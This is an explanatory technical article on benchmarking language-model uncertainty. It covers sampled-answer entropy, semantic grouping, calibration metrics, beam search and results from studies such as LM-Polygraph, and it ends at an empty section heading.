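# Measuring language model uncertainty from varied responses, compared with conformal prediction benchmarks

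## What does a benchmark of model uncertainty measure?

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks of language models report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. A benchmark of uncertainty also measures how sure the model was. Some put the same question to the model many times and measure how much the answers differ. Others use conformal prediction, a statistical procedure that turns the model's scores for possible answers into a set of plausible ones, and take the size of that set as the model's uncertainty.

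In *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) use two models answering the same multiple-choice question to show what accuracy misses. Both give the highest probability to option A, which is correct, so they score the same on accuracy. But one model might put 95% on A and the other 40%, with the rest spread over the wrong options. Ye and colleagues compare them to two students who choose the same exam answer with different degrees of understanding. Accuracy also misses this difference when the answers are wrong, and there it matters more. As ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*, a user can check a doubtful answer, or send the question to a stronger model or a person. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence doesn't alert the user to do either.

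### How one prompt yields many answers

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how they generate text. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The software then picks a token, usually at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The process repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

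Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides each logit $z_i$ by the temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A benchmark that measures response spread (how much answers differ over repeated runs) gives different results for the same model when only the temperature changes. For example, if three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. With the same logits, the leading token's probability rises to about 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 51% at temperature 2.

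The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In that sense, a model has a distribution over complete answers. Nobody could write out this distribution, but each run of the prompt draws one sample from it.

At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the answers should be identical, but in practice they can still differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to the way servers process requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and commonly used software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Because computers round numbers as they add them, the order can change a result slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change is enough to swap them, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Some of the spread in answers may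 therefore come from other people's traffic on the server.

The designer of a benchmark also can't always choose the temperature. According to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the only temperature allowed is the default of 1. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting.

### Uncertainty in the question and uncertainty in the model

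Answers can vary because the question leaves room for variation (data uncertainty, also called aleatoric) or because the model lacks knowledge (model uncertainty, also called epistemic). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates data uncertainty with a fair coin, where no extra training data or context would let a model predict heads with better than 50% probability. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) illustrates model uncertainty with a question about an event that took place after the model's training, where more information would help.

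Repeated sampling does not tell the two apart by itself. Suppose a model answers "heads" five times out of ten for the coin, and names each team five times out of ten when asked who won a match played after its training. A count of differing answers gives both questions the same score, but the model is missing information only about the match. A model can also know the answer and still produce several valid responses, as *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes, because the question is ambiguous or the answer can be phrased correctly in several ways.

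The usual remedy is to choose questions with one clear answer and assume that any remaining variation comes from the model. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) uses factual and mathematical questions and explicitly treats data uncertainty as negligible, though it acknowledges that some ambiguity may persist. Xia and colleagues argue that a benchmark of unambiguous questions cannot show how a method behaves on ambiguous ones, and they call for a dataset in which researchers can control the degree of ambiguity. Their own experiments suggest that "unambiguous" is a matter of degree, though, since they attribute some of the variation on TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, to ambiguous language.

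*The Origins of Stochasticity* calls the split between data and model uncertainty too crude for language models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, propose classifying uncertainty by whether it enters through the prompt, the reasoning steps, the model's learned parameters or the sampled output. They class variation between sampling runs as a mixture of data and model uncertainty. That seems right, so a benchmark of how much responses vary measures model uncertainty only to the extent that its questions exclude data uncertainty.

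### Where the score comes from

A benchmark can obtain an uncertainty score from how much a model's responses vary, from the confidence the model states, or from its token probabilities. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests 27 methods on medical consultations and divides them in much the same way. Thirteen compare repeated responses, four ask the model for its own assessment, and ten analyse token probabilities.

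To measure response spread, a researcher runs the same prompt several times and compares the answers. If seven of ten runs give the same answer, the 70% agreement can serve as a rough confidence score. Better methods first group answers that mean the same thing, then compute entropy, a standard measure of how evenly probability is spread. Measuring response spread needs no access to the model's internals, but every run adds computation. Xia and colleagues generated 20 extra answers per question.

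Asking a model to state its confidence takes one call. In ConfidenceBench, the prompt asks for an option from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100. UBench, by Xunzhi Wang and colleagues (2024), also relies on stated confidence. The weakness of this method is that the number is itself generated text. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that it may partly reflect the prompt's wording or the model's habits in following instructions. Models also tend to overstate their confidence, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that better prompting does not consistently remove this tendency.

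Token probabilities come directly from the logits. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher can read the probability of each option letter in a single pass, without sampling. But researchers may not have access to these probabilities. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes OpenAI's error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", although the same user still got some from GPT-5.1. OpenAI's official reference, *Create chat completion*, says only that parameter support can differ by model. A benchmark that needs logits may therefore have to leave out many commercial models or use a substitute for the logits.

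Methods often combine these elements. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that reports its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, each standing for a band ten points wide. The study averages the midpoints of all ten bands, weighting each by the probability the model gives its digit, instead of using only the digit the model outputs. If the model gives 60% to the digit 9 and 40% to the digit 5, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.79. The study also samples several responses, takes the majority answer and averages the confidences stated in the responses that give that answer.

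The scores also differ in what they describe. Liu and colleagues use "uncertainty" for a property of the question, how widely the model's answers spread, and "confidence" for a property of one particular answer. Low uncertainty usually comes with high confidence. But if a model answers "Paris" in 95% of runs and a benchmark happens to draw "Lyon", the uncertainty about the question is low and so is the confidence in that answer.

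Conformal prediction works at a different level from all of these. It takes an existing score and uses questions with known answers to set the threshold that decides which candidate answers enter the set. Ye and colleagues write that the procedure can take any rough measure of uncertainty, from any model, and give it a statistical guarantee. In their benchmark, they took scores from the logits for open models. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose exact logits were hard to obtain, they sampled 50 answers per question and used the frequency of each option. The two families are therefore not strict alternatives, since varied responses can supply the scores for a conformal benchmark. The procedure needs a score for every candidate answer, so a stated probability for each option would be enough, but a single stated confidence in option A would not.

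### How to tell whether a score is any good

A score of 80% is useful only if it bears some relation to being right. The best-known test is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sums up the departures from this ideal. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

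$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\right|$$

Here is an invented model that answers 100 questions and reports only two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points | 9 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points | 2 points |

The ECE is 11 points, or 0.11. The model is overconfident in the upper row and slightly underconfident in the lower. If all 100 answers go into one wide bin instead, average confidence is 78% and accuracy is 71%. The ECE drops to 0.07, even though the model is the same, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. This is why ffrench-Constant and colleagues, who use ten equal-width bins, caution that ECE depends on the choice of bins.

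A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence is useless for finding mistakes. If the invented model attached 71% confidence to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its right and wrong answers would all have the same score. To measure how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The invented model in the table scores about 0.56, so its two confidence levels carry very little information about which answers are wrong. AUROC can't replace ECE either, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving both confidence levels would leave the AUROC at 0.56 but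 raise the ECE to 0.32.

ConfidenceBench prefers the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the score needs no bins, but it does not measure calibration alone. A model that is right 71% of the time and always states 71% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.206, which is worse than the 0.1875 that ConfidenceBench assigns to random guessing at 25% confidence. Five of the fifteen models scored above 0.1875, but a score only slightly above that baseline does not prove miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model has an expected score of at most 0.25, so the worst score, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367, points to miscalibration.

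### Ranking models and ranking methods

Researchers use these measurements either to compare models under a fixed method or to compare methods by how well their scores predict errors. Ye and colleagues compared nine open-source models or model series, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues compared 15 commercial ones. Xia and colleagues compared 12 methods on one model, LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct, over five datasets, with AUROC as one of two metrics.

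Set size and response spread rank models by how much uncertainty they show, while ConfidenceBench ranks them by how closely their stated confidence matches whether their answers are correct. Showing less uncertainty does not in itself make a model better, since a model that answers "B" to every question on every run has no response spread. Conformal set size is less exposed to this problem because its threshold comes from questions with known answers. The ConfidenceBench ranking need not match a ranking by accuracy, although the evidence for a difference at the very top is thin. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 82.7%, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated, but both have a Brier score of 0.103 when rounded to three decimals.

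Faults in a method for measuring uncertainty also affect any ranking of models based on it, so the differences found between methods are a reason to treat such rankings with caution. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that combining repeated samples beats a single stated confidence in most settings. In tests by Xia and colleagues, the ranking of methods depended on the questions. Asking the model for its confidence in a second turn gave the best results on TruthfulQA, which they ran as a multiple-choice test, but some of the worst on the free-form questions of TriviaQA.

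## How is uncertainty calculated from varied responses?

To calculate an uncertainty score from varied responses, a researcher fixes the prompt, chooses the number of answers k, decides which answers count as the same, and picks a formula. Each choice can change the score even if the model stays the same. For example, a researcher might ask a weak model "What is the capital of France?" ten times and get Paris six times, Lyon three times, and Marseille once.

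For the score to reflect only the randomness of sampling, every run must use exactly the same prompt. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked for "a single brief but complete sentence" and varied only the random seed, the number that determines the random draws. Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, also vary the prompt, so part of the spread they measure may come from the model's sensitivity to wording. Each run must also start without the earlier answers in the context. Otherwise, later answers may depend on earlier ones, and ten dependent answers carry less information than ten independent ones.

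### Majority share and entropy

On a multiple-choice or arithmetic question, software can group the answers by comparing letters or final numbers. If group $c$ contains $n_c$ of the $k$ answers, its share is $\hat p_c = n_c/k$. The simplest score is the share of the largest group:

$$\text{majority share} = \max_c \hat p_c = \frac{6}{10} = 0.6$$

Majority share ignores how the other answers are distributed. It would still be 0.6 if the other four answers were all Lyon, or if they were four different cities. Entropy takes every group into account:

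$$H = -\sum_c \hat p_c \ln \hat p_c$$

For the ten answers, Paris contributes 0.31, Lyon 0.36 and Marseille 0.23, for an entropy of 0.90. If the four answers other than Paris were all Lyon, the entropy would be 0.67, and if they were four different cities, it would be 1.23. These values are in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, the 0.90 nats would be 1.30 bits, so entropies from two papers can be compared directly only if they use the same unit.

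Entropy is zero when all $k$ answers match and reaches its maximum, $\ln k$, when they all differ. For ten answers, the maximum is 2.30. Researchers can convert entropy into an effective number of answers, $e^H$, which is easier to interpret. In this example, that number is about 2.5, so the model's answers are as spread out as if it chose evenly among two or three cities.

### Grouping answers by meaning

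Free-form answers are harder to group because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose that three of the six Paris answers are "Paris", two are "It's Paris" and one is "The capital is Paris". Software that compares exact text counts five groups instead of three, which raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.50 even though the model's uncertainty about the city is the same.

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul and colleagues, 2023) compares sampled responses, and *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a way of detecting invented facts. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which is computed after grouping answers by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues later added a version that needs no token probabilities and applied it to GPT-4.

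Both studies form the groups with an entailment model, which predicts whether one sentence implies another. The first answer starts a group. The software then compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, and adds it to a group if the two answers imply each other. An answer that matches no group starts a new one. The entailment model also needs the question as input, because "Paris" implies "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to "What is the capital of France?"

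Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small language model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Farquhar and colleagues also tested it but chose GPT-3.5, which they prompted to give one of the same three labels. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) and *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) still group answers with DeBERTa, and the second requires an entailment probability above 0.5 in both directions.

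The two-way test puts a vague answer and a specific one in separate groups, which isn't always desirable. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the answers fell into separate groups and the model appeared uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that the exact day probably did not matter for this question.

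Entailment models also make plain mistakes. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that they often fail to match a numeral with the same number written as a word, and wrongly match dates that are close together. It fixes the number problem by converting all numbers to digits before grouping. The table shows how such mistakes would change the scores in the Paris example.

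| Grouping | Group sizes | Majority share | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| Two "It's Paris" answers split off | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 1.28 | 3.6 |
| Lyon and Marseille merged | 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Paris and Lyon merged | 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.4 |

Mistakenly splitting a group always raises the entropy, and mistakenly merging two always lowers it. The majority share changes only if the mistake affects the largest group or creates a new largest one.

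Kuhn and colleagues checked their grouping against 300 hand-labelled generations and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a dataset of questions about a supplied passage. Each question needs several comparisons, so the share of questions with at least one mistake can be higher than these figures suggest. Larger language models also make mistakes when grouping answers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses one as the judge, cites audits that found about 94% accuracy on short factual questions. Most of the errors put long-winded refusals to answer in separate groups.

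*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the distance between their embeddings instead of using an entailment model. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. This method could wrongly group "Paris" with "Lyon", because both are large French cities and so are close in meaning. All grouping techniques test only whether answers match, not whether they are correct.

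### Semantic entropy with token probabilities

With three groups of 6, 3 and 1, the discrete version of semantic entropy is simply the 0.90 computed above. The original version weights each group by the model's own probabilities instead of counting answers. The probability of a meaning $c$, given the prompt $x$, is the sum of the probabilities of all the sentences $s$ that express it:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

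Researchers cannot list every sentence that means "Paris", so for each meaning they add up the probabilities of the sampled sentences that express it, then rescale the totals to sum to one.

Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probabilities of the tokens instead of adding them, so that longer sentences don't score lower just for having more tokens. A two-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 then counts as 0.5 instead of 0.25. They admit that this adjustment has little theoretical justification. In their tests, the discrete version predicted wrong answers about as well as the version with token probabilities, so a benchmark can use it on models whose token probabilities are unavailable with little loss in performance.

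Studies use the name "semantic entropy" for different calculations. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues averaged $-\ln P(c \mid x)$ over the groups, which gives the single Marseille answer as much weight as the six Paris answers. If each group's share of the ten answers is used as its probability, that formula gives 1.34. The 2024 formula weights each group by its probability and gives 0.90. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* averages over answers, which would also give 0.90 here. Published values are therefore comparable only if they were calculated with the same formula.

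### Mean pairwise similarity

Grouping forces a yes-or-no decision about every pair of answers. Mean pairwise similarity allows partial matches. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, give each pair of answers $y_i$ and $y_j$ a similarity, with 1 for a perfect match, and average over all the pairs:

$$\bar s = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} s(y_i, y_j)$$

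Ten answers form 45 pairs. If a pair scores 1 when the cities match and 0 when they differ, the Paris answers form 15 matching pairs and the Lyon answers form 3, so the mean score is 18/45 = 0.40. This estimates the chance that two new runs would agree. Unlike entropy, the mean score is higher when the model is more consistent.

With a graded measure of similarity, the result depends heavily on how the measure scores different answers. If it gave every pair of different French cities 0.5, the mean similarity of the same ten answers would rise from 0.40 to 0.70. Hobelsberger and colleagues use two measures, the closeness of the answers' embeddings and the probability of entailment, and note that entailment can catch contradictions that embeddings miss. *SIMBA UQ* (2025) reports that, in practice, cruder measures that treat each response as a set of tokens work best. These don't need an entailment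 model, but they give paraphrases lower similarity scores.

### How many answers are enough?

Ten answers give only a rough estimate. If the model's true probability of answering Paris is $p$, the standard error of the observed share, its typical random error, is:

$$\text{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}$$

For $p = 0.6$, the standard error is about 0.15 with ten answers and 0.07 with fifty. In about one in three sets of ten answers, "Paris" would appear four or fewer times, or eight or more. With fifty answers, a share that low or high would occur less than one time in a hundred. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers.

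Averaging over many questions in a benchmark largely cancels this random noise, but it does not remove bias. Majority share tends to be too high because it is always calculated from the largest group in the sample. If a model chose evenly among three cities, its true majority share would be one third, but in a sample of ten answers the largest group would contain at least four, a share of 0.4 or more.

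Entropy tends to understate uncertainty, mainly because a small sample misses rare answers. *Complexity in animal communication* (2013), a study that estimates entropy from samples of animal signals, gives a simple correction, which is to add $(m-1)/2k$, where $m$ is the number of groups and $k$ is the number of answers. For the ten answers this is 0.10, which raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.00. Fifty answers in the same three groups would need a correction of only 0.02. However, the formula requires knowing how many groups exist, which is hard to judge from a small sample. No correction can remove the bias in every case, because no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general (*SENECA*, 2026).

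McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The Good-Turing formula uses $f_1$, the number of groups with only one answer:

$$\text{estimated number of groups} = \frac{m\,k}{k - f_1} = \frac{3 \times 10}{10 - 1} \approx 3.3$$

The single Marseille answer suggests that other rare answers may exist. If all ten answers differed, the formula would divide by zero, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with a second estimate that uses entailment scores between answers. They then adjust the entropy to account for the missing groups.

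A test of the adjustment compared entropy from ten answers with a reference value computed from 100 answers and token probabilities. The reference is also an estimate, but a much better one than ten answers can provide. The adjusted score was closer to the reference than the unadjusted score in all 20 combinations of five models and four datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, the mean squared error fell from 0.68 to 0.45 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and from 1.68 to 0.80 on BioASQ, which has biomedical questions.

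Entropy grows with the number of answers, so benchmarks that use different values of $k$ are hard to compare. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) sampled programs from GPT-4o for 175 coding problems and grouped those that behaved the same way. Average entropy rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with thirty, even though the model had not become less certain, and grew much more slowly after that.

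*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* divides entropy by $\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of sampled answers, to make different sample sizes comparable. This puts the score between 0 and 1, but it also lowers the score as $k$ grows, even if the shares of each answer stay the same. With shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the entropy is the same for ten answers as for a hundred, but the normalised score drops from 0.39 to 0.19. Using the same $k$ for every model is safer.

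Researchers usually sample ten answers per question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, while Hobelsberger and colleagues used five for their similarity score. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough to predict which answers were wrong. Predicting errors is easier than measuring entropy accurately because the score only has to rank uncertain questions above certain ones.

### What temperature does to the score

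Suppose the model's true probabilities at temperature 1 are 60% for Paris, 30% for Lyon and 10% for Marseille, and each city is a single token. The temperature formula then gives these values at other settings:

| Temperature | Paris | Lyon | Marseille | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 0.59 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 | 2.5 |
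| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 1.04 | 2.8 |

The model's logits, and any information it has about France, are the same in every row. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) points out that each token's entropy falls to zero as the temperature approaches zero and rises to its maximum as the temperature grows without limit.

Other sampling settings have similar effects. Farquhar and colleagues use temperature 1 but also nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach a set total probability, in their case 90%. In the example, Paris and Lyon together reach 90%, so Marseille would never appear and the entropy would fall from 0.90 to 0.64.

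A low temperature can also hide errors. *HACK* (2025), which studies hallucinations that models produce with apparent certainty, found more of them in Mistral models at temperature 0.5 than at 1. But Kuhn and colleagues predicted wrong answers on TriviaQA best at 0.5, because higher temperatures made the answers more diverse but less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues, working with newer models, did not find their method particularly sensitive to sampling details. A benchmark that compares models by the raw spread of their answers still needs to use the same temperature for all of them. *SIMBA UQ* samples at several temperatures, but its scores then depend on which ones it includes.

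### Uncertainty about the prompt and confidence in one answer

Entropy belongs to the prompt, so it is 0.90 whether the user sees Paris or Marseille. A score for one chosen answer $y^*$ has to compare that answer with the samples. The simplest such score is the average dissimilarity:

$$U(y^*) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(1 - s(y_i, y^*)\bigr)$$

If matching cities count as 1 and different cities as 0, the score is 0.4 for Paris, 0.7 for Lyon and 0.9 for Marseille. The method assumes that a correct answer resembles the other samples more than an incorrect one does. Xiao and colleagues call this the consistency hypothesis and tested versions of it on eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and translating questions into database queries.

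Entropy can still help predict whether a particular answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues compute it from ten answers generated at temperature 1 and use it to judge a separate answer generated at temperature 0.1. A low temperature favours the model's most probable answer, so the separate answer will usually belong to the largest group. If that group contains nearly all of the ten answers, the entropy is low and the separate answer is likely to be typical of the model.

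The score for an answer can also take into account the confidence stated in each response. Hobelsberger and colleagues add up the confidence stated in the responses that give the majority answer, then divide that sum by the total confidence stated in all responses. If the stated confidence is the same in every response, the result is the majority share. But if it is 80% in each of the six Paris responses and 90% in each of the other four, the score for Paris falls from 0.60 to 0.57.

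### Beam search instead of random sampling

Random sampling often wastes runs on repeated answers when a model's answers are short. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, took ten samples per question from Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA and found that about 30–50% repeated an earlier sample when answers were two to four tokens long. They propose beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. It returns distinct answers with their probabilities, and the researcher weights each answer by its probability when computing the uncertainty score.

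If each city is one token, a beam of three would return Paris, Lyon and Marseille with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The dissimilarity score for Paris would be 0.4 on every run. Ten random samples would also give 0.4 on average, but with a standard error of 0.15. However, beam search leaves out everything beyond the top few answers. The texts it returns always differ, but they can mean the same thing, so several wordings of "Paris" can fill the list.

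Fadeeva and colleagues prove that the beam estimate has a lower expected squared error than random sampling whenever the $k$ answers in the beam cover more than $1 - 1/(2\sqrt{k})$ of the total probability. For ten answers, the threshold is about 84%. Only 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions they examined reached it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so beam search can also do better on the other questions.

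Their main measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, is how much answer quality improves when a system discards its most uncertain answers, scaled so that random discarding scores 0 and perfect discarding scores 1. They tested five scores on six models and averaged the results over six question-answering datasets. Beam search raised the ratio in 29 of the 30 comparisons and tied to three decimals in the other. The gains were modest. For the dissimilarity score, the ratio rose from 0.505 to 0.543 on base Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.477 to 0.478 on base Qwen 3 8B. The average gain across the six models was about 0.03, and for three of them the gain was no larger than the reported margin of error.

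Choosing a better temperature would probably not make sampling work as well as beam search. On 500-question subsets of TriviaQA and CoQA, Fadeeva and colleagues tried six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.7 and reweighted the samples to undo the effect of temperature. With the dissimilarity score, beam search beat sampling at all six temperatures on both datasets and with both models tested.

The results for scores that describe the prompt are less clear. On the base version of Gemma 3 4B, beam search improved semantic entropy from 0.401 to 0.472. Some of this gain may come from a change in formula, because the random-sampling version averaged over groups, as in 2023, while the beam version weighted them by probability. Average pairwise dissimilarity barely changed, from 0.469 to 0.467.

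Beam search's advantage over random sampling also depends on short answers. For the dissimilarity score on Gemma 3 4B, the advantage became negligible when answers were about seven tokens long, where random samples contain fewer duplicates. Beam search as tested also needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with models that provide only text.

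## What have benchmarks based on repeated responses found?

Researchers use repeated responses to test which uncertainty scores predict mistakes and to compare how consistently models answer. For short answers, scores from repeated sampling often predict mistakes no better than the probability of a single answer, which takes only one run. Repeated sampling is more useful for longer text and for models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

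### Measuring a score by rejecting answers

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) compared nearly 30 methods on question answering, translation, summarisation and fact-checking. The comparison used LM-Polygraph, a software library that runs many uncertainty methods on the same models and data.

AUROC requires every answer to be either right or wrong, but a translation can be partly good. The benchmark's main metric, the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) that Fadeeva and colleagues also used to test beam search, works with any grade of quality. The software rejects answers one at a time, most uncertain first, and plots the average quality of the rest. The ratio compares the area under this curve with the areas for random and perfect rejection:

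$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose a model gives five answers, and an uncertainty score ranks them from most to least uncertain: wrong, right, wrong, right, right. The table shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as answers are rejected one at a time in this order.

| Answers rejected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
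| Perfect order | 60% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| This score | 60% | 75% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 80.3% |
| Random order | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60.0% |

If we use the averages in place of the areas, the PRR is (80.3 − 60) / (87 − 60) = 0.75. A negative PRR means that rejecting answers at random would work better.

Like AUROC, PRR depends only on the order of the scores, so a high PRR doesn't show that the scores are calibrated. Vashurin and colleagues turn each score into a confidence that a user can read by fitting a curve on labelled examples, which maps the score to the quality of answers with similar scores. The version they recommend preserves the order of the answers, so the PRR hardly changes.

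### Which scores predict mistakes

Vashurin and colleagues tested the base versions of two open models, Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B v0.2, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The table gives the PRR for sequence probability, which is the probability of one whole answer, and for four scores that use repeated samples. The degree score is one minus the mean pairwise similarity, here measured by entailment. Lexical similarity measures overlapping wording instead. SAR ("shifting attention to relevance") combines token probabilities with similarity. It gives more weight to answers that resemble the others and to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. In each cell, Stable LM comes first and Mistral second.

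| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.28 / 0.33 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.35 / 0.47 | 0.43 / 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.26 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.40 / 0.48 | 0.35 / 0.43 |
| Degree score | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.35 / 0.41 | 0.27 / 0.34 | 0.40 / 0.44 |
| SAR | 0.33 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 0.67 | 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.48 |
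| Lexical similarity | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.34 / 0.40 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.42 / 0.46 |

On average, none of the four sampling scores beat sequence probability. The degree score did best on CoQA and TriviaQA, which have short free-form answers, but its lead over sequence probability was at most 0.09. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, sequence probability led all four by at least 0.06 for Mistral and 0.17 for Stable LM. This is expected, because repeated sampling only estimates, with added noise, what the logits give directly. On GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, the best methods reached 0.50 for Stable LM and 0.53 for Mistral, and neither used repeated answers.

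Sampling did better on translation and summarisation. SAR averaged 0.26 for both models, while sequence probability averaged 0.12 for Stable LM and 0.18 for Mistral. But the ranking also depended on how the researchers graded the output. When they graded Mistral's German-to-English translations with COMET, a standard translation metric, average token entropy scored 0.51 and the degree score 0.34. When they used AlignScore instead, the degree score was higher, at 0.29 to 0.15. AlignScore checks whether one text supports another, much as an entailment model does, so it may favour scores built on entailment.

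Vashurin and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and sorted the answers by length. For answers of one or two characters, sequence probability had a PRR of 0.71 and the degree score had 0.64. For answers longer than 210 characters, sequence probability had 0.26 and the degree score had 0.63. The direction of this change matches the results by task, but the size of the gap is probably misleading. With AlignScore as the grade, the degree score never exceeded 0.31 on any single translation or summarisation dataset, yet it reached 0.77 or more in two of the pooled length bands. The average AlignScore was above 0.8 for translations and below 0.1 for summaries. A score could therefore have a high pooled PRR largely because it separates translations from summaries, even if it is not good at identifying bad translations.

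For models that return only text, the alternative to sampling is stated confidence. Vashurin and colleagues compared the two on CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU, using instruction-tuned versions of Stable LM and Mistral, and GPT-4o-mini. The best sampling score had a higher average PRR than the best form of stated confidence on all three models: 0.38 against 0.25 on Stable LM, 0.36 against 0.31 on Mistral, and only 0.42 against 0.40 on GPT-4o-mini. On MMLU alone, stated confidence did clearly better for GPT-4o-mini, with 0.44 against 0.32. A benchmark with only multiple-choice questions could therefore rank stated confidence above sampling.

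### Does sampling add anything to probability?

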